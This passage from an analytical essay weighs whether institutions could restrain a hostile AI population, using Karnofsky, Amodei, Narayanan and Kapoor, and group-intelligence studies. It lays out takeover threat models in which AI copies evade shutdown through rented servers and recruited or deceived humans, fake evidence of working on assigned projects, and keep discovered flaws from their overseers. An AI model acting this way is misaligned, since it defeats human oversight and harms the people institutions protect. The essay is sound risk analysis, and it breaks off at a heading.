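which is a little over 300 million years. Divided up, that is 300 million copies running for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparisons, this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and somewhere between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. A copy that never sleeps also puts in about four times the hours of a full-time employee.

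The result is a total amount of running time, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, they could run 1.2 billion, which would complete the same 300 million years of running time in three months.

These figures are a 2022 estimate based on a forecast for 2036, and changing them makes a large difference. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. With her central figure and the same training run, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. He replies that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies, but at a later date. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls Cotra's report prescient in many ways and credits it with predicting the current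 AI boom, but that success doesn't confirm the two numbers Karnofsky divided to estimate how many copies could run.

The first 300 million copies would be only a starting point. If they can do the work of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, they can earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. The added copies can then do the same, and Karnofsky thought the population could quickly reach billions. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2023), has a section headed "AI population explosion".

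Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would be alarmed, even though these people would have no bodies on Earth and would be no cleverer than we are. He thinks a large population of AIs should alarm us for the same reason.

### Staying out of reach of the off switch

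Karnofsky agrees that the authorities could hinder the AIs by turning off servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some property where nobody can shut them down. Human allies, whether deceived, threatened or promised a reward, could rent buildings and servers in their own names. To an investigator, the operation might look like a share-trading firm that rents a lot of computing power. Alternatively, the copies might stay on their developer's machines and fake evidence that they were working on its projects.

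Keeping the number of copies small would not necessarily help. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit some people, earn money and rent more servers.

Karnofsky calls all this speculative and doesn't rest his case on any one route. Several of the routes depend on poor computer security. As evidence that security is poor, he offers a list of serious breaches, some quotations and a web cartoon, which he calls "not-exactly-rigorous" support. Human allies might go to the police, but copies that did most of the work themselves would need few allies.

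Karnofsky expects warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the AIs to rebels in civil wars and revolutions, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks, wait for a chance to act together, and then move quickly. Some readers objected that the comparison also applies to people, who would have every reason to start fighting quickly if they saw a takeover coming, and would almost all be on the same side. That helps only if they can recognise the signs, which may be hard because Karnofsky's AIs behave well most of the time.

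### What corporations lack

If a population of copies is a collective, it is natural to compare it with existing collectives, such as corporations. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, concludes that a corporation is superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, and at most as good as a very able person at everything else. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have had its best player compete and would probably still have lost to the world champion.

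According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Nobody knows how to combine the strategic judgement of a thousand managers the way a prediction market, where people bet on future events, combines forecasts. Companies are therefore usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. This matters for agencies too, because catching an adversary who plans ahead depends partly on strategy.

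Corporations have no advantage in speed, and they do little to improve the way they think. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass confident managers, and attempts at reform tend to produce more bureaucracy rather than better executives. Outsiders can generally understand a corporation's plans, because a person had to think of them.

The people inside a corporation also limit how far it will go. Managers can go to prison for what they do on its behalf. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the shareholders might profit, but whoever arranged it would bear most of the risk. Even the people in a tobacco company would refuse to help destroy humanity. The competitors and governments that hold a company in check also think at least as well as it does, and just as fast.

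Arbital then considers a hypothetical AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and lists what it might have that a corporation lacks.

- It could run through a long chain of reasoning much faster than people can.
- It could build one larger mind. A company that needs more thinking has to hire more people, who then have to explain things to one another in words. The AI might give a single mind more hardware, and so solve problems that no number of separate minds could.
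- It could add copies that cooperate perfectly as more computing power became available.
- It could improve its own workings at a much more basic level than a company can reorganise its staff.

Some further advantages depend on these. One is a lead over rival AI projects. If the leading project is two months ahead of the next, and its AI comes to think 100 times as fast as a person, the AI can do nearly 17 years' worth of thinking in those two months. A sufficiently clever AI might also overcome its lack of material resources by inventing new technology, or use tactics that no human has imagined.

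This list is a good answer to the claim that AI will be safe because corporations are. Arbital describes the differences only as potential ones, though, and the list is not evidence that an AI will have all of them. Some of the advantages are also better established than others. Computers already do many things faster than people, but perfect cooperation among copies is a conjecture that researchers can test. Karnofsky's argument depends only on the cooperation, since the copies he imagines are neither cleverer nor faster than people. Arbital's paperclip maker could be dangerous with very few copies if its other advantages were large enough.

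### A country of geniuses, or ten minds

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or together, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says that the number of copies matches the projected size of computer clusters in about 2027.

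Amodei asks what a national security adviser ought to think if a country of 50 million such people appeared somewhere in the world and could think ten times as fast as we do. They would do as much thinking as 500 million people of the same ability working at our speed. Karnofsky's population is of a similar size, though he reached his figure differently, and neither figure is a measurement. Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, though slow software and the physical world might hold it back.

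He also answers the objection that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as people do. Humans vary enormously, but AI systems may share the same flaws because companies train them with similar methods. Training is so expensive that nearly all systems might derive from a few base models. If some technology favours the attacker, a few hostile copies might do great harm even when most others are on our side.

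Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, counts far fewer minds. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined between one and five companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies. "That means there's basically 10 minds", he said, though his ranges allow anything from one to fifteen. He was talking about values. If every copy of a model wants the same things, a million copies add a great deal of labour but no new point of view, and they all share any flaw in those values.

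This is mostly bad for an institution, which cannot hope to find a disaffected minority among the copies in the way that police find informers in a gang. But copies that share their values probably share their mistakes as well. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.9, then by the formula for the effective number of minds, a million copies are equivalent to 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, independent judges. The AI would learn hardly anything from polling them that it could not learn from one copy, and a deception that fooled one would probably fool the rest. The copies are therefore much better at searching a million accounts than at deciding whether their overall plan is sound.

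### When checks fail together

To reach the warning that checks fail together once cognitive parity is lost, Rost applies six tests for any body that holds public authority. People must be able to accept its authority as legitimate, hold it to account, correct it or shut it down, and contest its decisions. It should act only where lower levels of government cannot, and the wider system should survive its failure. Only legitimacy, accountability and the power to contest decisions fail together, because all three require overseers who can judge what the body is doing, while the other three run into trouble for other reasons.

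Checks are much more effective together when they fail independently. If an agency has three independent checks that each miss one breach in ten, a breach gets past all of them with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if in a fifth of cases the adversary does something nobody at the agency can understand, so that all three checks fail, the chance that a breach gets through rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or slightly more than one in five. A fourth check of the same kind would make almost no difference.

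Rost writes about an AI that governs, so only part of this applies to an AI that an institution is trying to restrain. An adversary does not claim a right to rule, and the question of whether it respects the powers of local government does not apply to it. The part about accountability applies much better. Rost divides accountability into seeing what a body does, making it explain itself, and punishing it for failure. A regulator does much the same when it obtains a suspect firm's records, questions its directors and fines it. A regulator that cannot interpret the records or judge the answers will not know when to impose a fine. Rost also extends the point beyond governing systems, to any case in which the gap between a system and its overseers widens faster than their tools for interpreting it improve.

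Other safeguards need much less understanding. A guard can refuse to open a door, and a technician can cut the power, without following the AI's reasoning. Rost warns that a formal power to override does little if the AI can get around it in practice, as the copies Karnofsky describes do by moving to rented servers. Still, if an institution relies partly on such barriers, its checks do not all depend on people's ability to follow the AI's reasoning.

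Two features of Rost's analysis limit how much it adds to the case for a population of copies. One is that Rost assumes an AI whose abilities substantially exceed those of every human institution, and works out what would follow without giving any reason to expect such a gap. The other is the difference between reasoning that people have no access to and reasoning they could not follow even with full access. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, the court could not compel the developer to reveal how it worked. The program was simple enough for people to understand, but the developer kept it a trade secret. Better tools or stronger laws might deal with such secrecy, but not with reasoning that is beyond any human mind.

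A person could follow what any one of Karnofsky's human-level copies was thinking, so the copies would not create a gap of the second kind. The difficulty would be their number. If 300 million copies each wrote one report a day, and an agency had 10,000 inspectors who could each read 30 a day, the inspectors would read 300,000 reports, or one in every thousand. Every check that relies on reading the reports would suffer at once, much as Rost describes.

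### What the view has to assume

The case for treating an AI as a collective requires that the copies have enough hardware, share their aims, and can work together efficiently. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has raised the most direct objection to the hardware requirement. Karnofsky's large numbers assume that training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it. But developers have increasingly improved their models by using more computing power on each task after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computing power per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Karnofsky's 300 million would become 3 million. Alternatively, the developer could keep the same number of copies and run each one 100 times more slowly, which would reduce even the top of Amodei's range of speeds to human speed.

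An earlier version of Ord's analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives the rule of thumb that using ten times as much computing per task improves a model about as much as using 10^0.7 times as much, or roughly five times, in its initial training. Matching the gain from a tenfold larger training run therefore takes about 27 times as much computing per task, which reduces the number of copies that can run from 300 million to about 11 million. The first human-level systems might even cost more to run than people cost to employ. In that case, the copies could not earn enough from ordinary work to pay for more hardware, and Karnofsky's feedback loop would not start until costs fell.

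This objection weakens if developers use the extra computing during training instead. They can let a model think for a long time, then train a new model to reach the same answers quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by repeatedly training itself to predict the results of its own slow search through possible moves. A developer who did the same for general reasoning might get a capable model that takes little computing to run, as Karnofsky assumed. Copies are also much easier to spread across locations than a training run is, so an institution might have to find many sites rather than one.

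Critics have also questioned Karnofsky's numbers on cost. They point out that at 2021 prices a training run of 10^30 FLOP would cost about 10 trillion dollars, roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Prices should be much lower by 2036, but a project on anything like that scale would attract governments. The critics expect rival states to compete fiercely for chips, energy and materials long before then, and to want the resulting system for military purposes. Their involvement could deprive an AI of hardware, but it could also give the AI a secure site with its own power supply and staff who are used to secrecy.

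Karnofsky openly assumes that the AIs share aims, since his essay asks only what would happen if AIs were pointed at defeating humanity. Readers have asked why one AI's hostile goals should match another's. Similar training gives some reason to expect this of copies of a single model, but the case is weaker for models from different companies, where it rests on the similar methods that Amodei mentions. Amodei also doubts that models pursue one coherent goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and can behave differently in different circumstances. Two copies of one model given different work might therefore not pursue the same goal. Amodei still thinks some bad behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and expects models to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks.

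Karnofsky says least about how hard it would be for the AIs to coordinate. He remarks in a footnote that they would have many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to one another. Email would let them communicate, but it would not organise them. In a hierarchy with one manager for every ten below, 300 million workers would need about 33 million managers on nine levels, and a message between distant branches could pass through 17 of them. Copies could pass the message on almost instantly, but they might lose or distort part of it. Experiments can show whether copies of one model really avoid such losses.

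The critics make a similar point about the people putting the copies to work. A manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, create a hierarchy and keep them from duplicating one another's work. Research might be easy enough to divide up that this would matter little, and more capable AIs might do the managing. But turning research into products takes physical prototypes, trials, customers and permission from regulators, and having more thinkers does little to speed up some of these. The critics still find Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, because they do not think an AI takeover would need hundreds of millions of copies.

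## The view that institutions keep their lead by using AI themselves

By the time anyone can build an AI that rivals an agency, the agency can presumably buy something similar. Some writers therefore expect a hostile AI to face institutions that also have AI, whereas most of the argument so far has assumed that people have no AI of their own. These writers think institutions would keep their lead because they start with more people, more money and the law on their side.

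Institutions can keep their lead this way only if they get comparable systems in time, those systems serve them, and people can act on what the systems report.

### People with tools

Grace gives a modest version of the argument in the AI Impacts essay. She writes that human-level capability is a "moving target" because people keep getting better tools. A tool does a piece of work when somebody asks for it, while an agent pursues a goal by itself. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster in late 2022, when artists could use image generators. If people always have tools that can do what agents can do, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead on important tasks.

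Grace argues that a smaller gap between agents and people with tools would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, for instance by subsidising human involvement in the economy. She does not claim that people with tools would beat agents.

She also lists some advantages that agents might keep. Training a powerful system may always produce an agent, in which case there would be no tool version. An agent can fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool that handles one part of a job works without information about what that part is for. People also use their own minds more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic will use it in the supermarket, where most people wouldn't bother to get out a calculator. This advantage disappears for a large financial decision, when using the calculator is worth the trouble.

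How much slower a person with an AI tool is than an AI agent working alone depends on the length of the task. Roughly, if the person needs five minutes to explain a problem and read the answer, and the AI needs one minute to solve it, the person and the tool together take six times as long as the agent would. On a 40-hour job with twenty such exchanges, the person loses 100 minutes, or about 4%.

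Grace therefore expects agents to do best at rapid dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, while people with tools do most of the large one-off tasks, such as advanced science. This is only partly reassuring, because pursuing an adversary who reacts to every move is a fast-changing strategic situation. On her argument, institutions have more hope of preparing well for such an adversary than of catching it. Preparation is more like a large one-off task, since an agency can spend months repairing its software or working out how to respond to an attack.

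She adds that employers have a reason to avoid even agents that perform well, because nobody can yet be sure what the agents value or how they will behave. This reason would apply more strongly to police forces and courts than to most employers. They might reasonably keep using people and tools instead of agents, and so be slower than an adversary.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor have developed an influential account of how people could stay in charge of advanced AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they expect people and organisations to keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A growing share of people's work would consist of controlling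 AI. They call the idea of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

Their main claim about capacity is that biology does not set the limits of human ability. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from the same year, argues that human intelligence is special because people master tools, and that AI is one of those tools. Advances in AI can therefore make people more capable as well as machines.

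Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses extremely fast, objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for accurate forecasting. He saw no reason to think humans are anywhere near the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he misread their claim, which is about people equipped with tools rather than brains alone. Nobody thinks a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict an election. Modern forecasters can do it tolerably well because they have polls, training and software, and they will improve as these do.

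The two also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. In chess, a player who can calculate more will see further and win. A forecast depends much more on the data, and the calculation is fairly simple, so a good team with ordinary software can learn almost everything the data can show. If this is right, an AI that thought a thousand times as much about next month's election would predict the result little better than the team, and its long-range plans would fail about as often as anyone else's.

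Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but it seems weaker there. Forecasters can consult each other and redo their calculations, while an official who answers a call from a persuasive AI is usually alone and has to reply at once. An institution could therefore keep up at forecasting even as its members are persuaded, one at a time, to help the adversary.

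They also hold that many limits on an AI's power come from outside it, such as regulation and the way organisations work, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore do not expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to produce superintelligence. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

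This exception is more prominent in their later work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement among their four lines of research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggests that agents cannot yet do open-ended research.

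The same three authors see a growing gap between how AI performs on open-ended tasks and on tasks where success is easy to verify. An adversary's work includes both kinds. A hole in a piece of software is easy to verify, because the attack either works or fails, while a long campaign against a government is very open-ended. We might therefore expect an AI to become dangerous at attacking software well before it becomes dangerous at running such a campaign, and institutions to need help with their software first.

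### A balance of power

An institution might not need to match the adversary by itself. If many companies and governments own powerful AI, any one system that turns hostile will face all the others. A system with 1% of the world's AI processing power would face 99 times as much. States have often allied to keep an ambitious neighbour in check, and owners of AI would have the same reason to do so.

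In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls this argument a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. Part of his own case supports it, since a lone system that copied itself in a world with few AIs would have little competition for server space.

He replies that the balance holds only while the AIs stay on different sides. If AIs in general have goals that conflict with ours and are willing to coordinate, it no longer matters who owns them, because the AIs that people were relying on for help would also be working against them. He writes that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

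The number of systems that would have to change sides depends on how they are related. To use invented figures, a hostile system with 1% of all AI processing needs a little under half of the rest to reach 50%. It would have to persuade many others if every system had its own design and goals. But suppose that 60% of all processing runs copies of one model, and that the hostile system is one of those copies. If they all have the same hidden aim, they start with a majority and have nobody to persuade. The number of owners is therefore a poor measure of the balance of power if most of them rent the same model.

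The other AIs could leave people exposed to an attack without joining it. In a later post, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky considers the hope that some AIs could expose the faults of others, but warns that a system with its own aims might best advance them by not reporting the most important problems it finds. People could then own nearly all the AI in the world and still get no warning from it.

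The same post contains the best reply to him. Coordination is harder between AI systems that differ in their abilities and in what their developers reward them for. A deceptive AI would have to fool many different AIs as well as the people. Karnofsky gives the example of several AIs that earn rewards only by finding and repairing security flaws. One that kept a flaw secret for later use would gain little, because another might report it first.

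AIs that want to combine against us face a further difficulty. They don't need the same goals, but each must expect to gain more from a deal with the others than from carrying on as before, and must trust the others to keep the deal after they have won. States find such promises hard to make. AIs might be better at it, and Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that they will eventually coordinate so well that using one to check another is hopeless. The balance of power therefore protects us better against AIs of roughly human ability with different designs than against much more capable ones or many copies of one model.

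### Getting the systems in time

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI spreads slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are costly. According to a summary of their essay, they expect its use in safety-critical areas to lag decades behind what the technology can do. Many of the institutions we rely on to restrain wrongdoers work in such areas, so their view implies that these institutions will be slow to adopt the AI they would need to keep their lead.

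Their example from government is air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though better equipment is available and the problems caused by not modernising have become obvious. Medicine has moved slowly too. In an American Medical Association survey they cite, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

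Easy access does not guarantee use either. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, and almost a year later fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. A survey could count an agency as using AI because one employee used a chatbot to tidy up emails, and we would learn very little from that about the agency's ability to catch anyone.

At least one public body with a large budget and an urgent need has not waited decades to adopt AI. By February 2026 the Pentagon was already a customer of Anthropic, and was arguing with the company over what the military could do with its models. A local court or a small regulator may not be able to move as quickly.

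The companies that develop AI are at the other extreme. Their staff can use a new model before it goes on sale, without going through a procurement process. If an AI inside one of these companies became an adversary, it would be the newest model, while the agency trying to restrain it might be using one several years old.

A simple model shows how much the delay could cost. Suppose that the useful thinking an AI can do on given hardware grows by a factor of g each year, that the institution's systems are L years behind the adversary's, and that the institution has h times as much hardware. The institution is ahead for as long as

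g^L < h.

Suppose that g is 3 and h is 10, so that the amount of work each machine can do triples every year and the institution has ten times as much hardware as the adversary. If the institution is eighteen months behind in adopting AI, the adversary gets 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times as much from each machine, and the institution is still ahead by a factor of nearly two. The two are level when the delay is about 2.1 years. With a delay of three years, the adversary gets 27 times as much from each machine, and the institution is well behind. To make up for a delay of ten years, the institution would need almost 60,000 times as much hardware as the adversary. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a body that is slow to adopt AI can't easily make up for the delay by buying more hardware.

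In a 2026 interview with *Persuasion*, Narayanan says that many bottlenecks stand between AI's capabilities and its effects, "both good and bad". That is plausible for effects in the ordinary economy. A company that wants to replace its accountants with AI has to buy a product, reorganise the office and satisfy its auditors. But a hostile AI, like a thief, would not need an auditor's approval, so these delays could slow an institution much more than its adversary.

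In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow adoption supports their view of the labour market, while their view of misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders. This distinction is right, and it means that someone can accept everything they say about AI adoption in offices and hospitals and still expect attackers to win.

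Critics have challenged the argument on different grounds. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it like past technologies. It also warns against slowing down our own defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Faster spread would help institutions, because if AI spreads through the whole economy in a couple of years, some of it will reach the agencies.

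Defenders can also point out that some barriers to using AI disappear quickly. The use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 chose the model automatically, because people no longer had to learn when to pick one. A supplier could likewise improve an agency's tools overnight if the agency already had the product. Removing other barriers takes political effort. Kapoor and colleagues describe institutions as an important source of stability that "need serious reforms", and they want society's resilience to become central to the way it manages AI risks. This position is more cautious than the claim that institutions will keep their lead, since it suggests only that they might keep it if they are reformed in time.

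### Whose systems they are

Nearly all public bodies cannot train a frontier model themselves and have to rent one, which gives the supplier some say in what they can do with it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how this can go wrong. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #156 Part 1* (2026), the Pentagon wanted AI companies to agree to all legal uses of their models without being able to ask what those uses were. Anthropic accepted military use, including in weapons that kill, but refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

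The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Mowshowitz, a critic of the Pentagon's position, thought that cancelling the contract would matter little, but that the label would cause severe and expensive logistical problems and substantially damage American military power. Whichever side was right, the company could limit how one of the most powerful institutions in the world used its systems, and that institution could do the company serious harm only by also harming itself.

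An institution can at least argue with a supplier or sue it. It has a harder problem if its own AI and the AI it is trying to restrain come from the same model, because both may then have the same faults. If training has given that model a hidden aim that conflicts with ours, the AI helping the institution has the same aim as the AI it is meant to help restrain.

Shared weaknesses in ability are less one-sided than shared weaknesses in judging evidence. If the agency's copy of the model cannot find a hole in the agency's software, the adversary's copy will probably miss it too, and the hole does no harm. But a weakness in judging evidence hurts only the party that has to judge. If the model tends to accept a certain kind of forged invoice as genuine, the agency will be deceived, while the adversary knows the invoice is false because it made it.

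Buying from several developers would reduce this danger only if their models make different mistakes. It also costs more, and there are only a few developers to choose from. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. That would make an institution less dependent on any one company, but it would also make the same models available to everyone the institution is trying to restrain.

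### People as the slow link

Even an agency with excellent and loyal AI has to decide what to do with the AI's reports. Karnofsky illustrates the difficulty with Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire adults to run it. One adult tells the child that another is a fraud, and the other denies it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the child could work out who is right, and says it would depend on the details.

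How much AI helps an institution depends partly on whether the institution can check what the AI tells it. If an AI reports that stolen money is in a certain account, an investigator can check, even if the account was hard to find. If it reports that a harmless-looking contract will leave the agency powerless in five years, and another AI disagrees, the investigator may have no way to tell which is right. AI would help institutions a great deal with the first kind of question but might not help with the second.

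The work that people do themselves also limits how much AI can speed up an institution. Suppose a fraud case lasts 100 working days, 20 of which people spend holding hearings, making decisions and signing orders. An AI that did everything else instantly would cut the case to 20 days. The agency would be five times as fast, but improving the AI further would not make it any faster. Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it up, because earlier technology had already made most of the possible gains there. Regulation and other outside constraints keep the slow parts from speeding up.

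Courts may suffer most from this. In legal services, they write, competition is so strong that gains from AI tend to feed an arms race instead of benefiting society. If everybody had the superintelligent lawyer that Zuckerberg proposes, and both sides filed ten times as many arguments, a judge without AI would have ten times as much to read. The court could become slower even though both sides were better equipped.

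*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that enhanced humans would be no more competitive with a superintelligence than a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology would have been with a Model T. The page is about improving people's brains or connecting them to computers, and an agency that buys software does neither. But the comparison still applies wherever a person in the middle of the process limits the speed of the whole organisation.

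Institutions can respond to familiar offences without waiting for a person, as a bank does when its software blocks a suspicious card payment. To respond as quickly to an unfamiliar attack, the bank would have to let an AI use its own judgement, and the speed would help only if the AI acted in the bank's interest.

How much an institution can safely delegate to AI thus depends on who is right about AI control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm whether or not it has the aims its developers intended. Narayanan and Kapoor think such control is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI Futures Project says it is not enough. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an agency can hand over its fastest decisions without being certain of its AI's aims. Otherwise, it has to keep people in charge of those decisions and accept the delay, even against an adversary that acts faster.

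## How far groups exceed their best member

An agency that keeps people in charge of its decisions depends on how well those people think together. Most experiments on this compare a group with its average member, which makes groups look stronger than they are. Suppose one person in five can solve a puzzle. A group of four then contains at least one solver with probability 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If the others recognise the solution, groups will solve the puzzle about three times as often as individuals, even though no group does anything its best member couldn't do alone.

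An agency benefits even from a group that only matches its best member, since it rarely knows in advance which investigator will solve a case. But if the adversary is cleverer than every investigator, the agency needs groups that outperform their best member, and the evidence that groups can do this varies heavily by task.

### Chess against the world

Chess is a hard test for a group because one bad move can lose an otherwise well-played game. A player with a 1% chance of making a losing blunder on each move has a 54% chance (0.99^62) of getting through 62 moves without one.

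In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played one game over the internet against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each turn took two days. Four young analysts, aged between 14 and 19, recommended moves, the team had 18 hours to discuss them and vote, and the move with the most votes was played. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other, and later admitted that he had been reading the World's discussion forum.

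The World played so well partly because its members pooled their analysis as well as voting. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst, kept a record of every line of play that people suggested and every refutation they found. Stronger players began sending her their ideas, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. After move 50 the World could still have drawn with perfect play. On move 54 it followed Krush's advice to give up a pawn, which allowed Kasparov to force a win. Another analyst had recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the World had no reliable way to recognise that it was the right one.

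In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with a crowd of more than 143,000. Each side had 24 hours to make a move, and the crowd chose its moves by vote. LatestLY's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw* (2025) reports that Chess.com, the host, had expected Carlsen to win by a wide margin. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that on the fifth move 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and that it fell only 700 votes short of being played. After that, with help from five coaches, the players started looking for moves that could lose them the game before they looked for good ones. Carlsen said that from some point after the opening they "didn't give me a single chance".

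The 143,000 people who signed up cast 508,000 votes in a game of 32 moves. That is about 16,000 votes a move, so only roughly one in nine of them voted on a typical move.

Other crowds have done worse. Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters in 1996, and Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand checkmated about 70,000 people in 2024. Carlsen also drew with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11. In these five games the crowd drew twice and never won. It played far better than its typical member, but its advisers included grandmasters, so it's hard to say whether it played better than its best member. A single draw with Carlsen is also weak evidence that a crowd is his equal, since strong players often draw with stronger ones.

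If corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, as Arbital claims, these games are a rough guide to how well an agency could plan against a clever opponent. They suggest that a well-organised crowd can approach the level of the best human. Chess programs play far better than that. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' survey explains that even a grandmaster with hours to think can't find a better move than a modern program does, and should take a surprising move as a sign that the program has found something the grandmaster missed. A crowd that plays about as well as Carlsen would be in much the same position.

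### Small groups and hard problems

Experiments on small groups allow better controls. AI Impacts lists several, beginning with a 1924 study in which people estimated an object's weight. The group's average was more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better. In 1932 Shaw gave spatial, logical and verbal problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups did much better, mostly because they solved problems more often, which could happen even if members didn't help each other. But there was also evidence of cooperation. On two problems that no one solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

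Adding members did not always help. When Taylor and Faust (1952) had people play a version of twenty questions, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

Laughlin and colleagues (2006) made the most relevant comparison, between a group and the best of the same number of people working separately. Participants had to work out a code in which each of ten letters stood for a different digit. On each turn, they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters and guessed at part of the code. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of individuals. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

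In a code like this, anyone who works out that A stands for 3 can prove it to the others, so the group keeps its correct deductions and members can build on each other's findings. Many of the problems investigators face are similar. If someone notices that a company's bank balance doesn't match its accounts, colleagues can check the figures and investigate further.

Proving that someone is lying is much harder. AI Impacts cites earlier research in which newly formed groups were no better than individuals at detecting deception. McHaney and colleagues (2015) found that groups whose members had worked together before did better than newly formed ones. This is mildly encouraging for agencies, whose investigators usually know one another, and less so for juries. These studies tested only human liars, not an AI with a superhuman understanding of people.

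The complexity of the task matters too. Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 1,200 people to solve puzzles such as assigning students to rooms under a list of constraints, which could be made harder by adding students, rooms and constraints. They measured efficiency as the quality of a solution relative to the time it took. On the simple versions, groups lost more from coordinating than they gained from one another. On the complex versions, groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual, but the highest-scoring individuals found solutions at least as good as the groups did.

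Woolley and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are good at everything, as some people seem to be. They tested groups on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, negotiation and a game of checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. This general ability depended more on how well the members coordinated than on their average intelligence or the intelligence of the cleverest member.

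The finding is disputed. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the published data and found little support for a general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and concluded that the members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) replied with data from 22 studies and more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills. An agency can improve a lot by reorganising its existing staff if Woolley and her colleagues are right, but if Bates and Gupta are right it has to hire cleverer people, and may not be able to find any as clever as the AI.

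### Information that only one member holds

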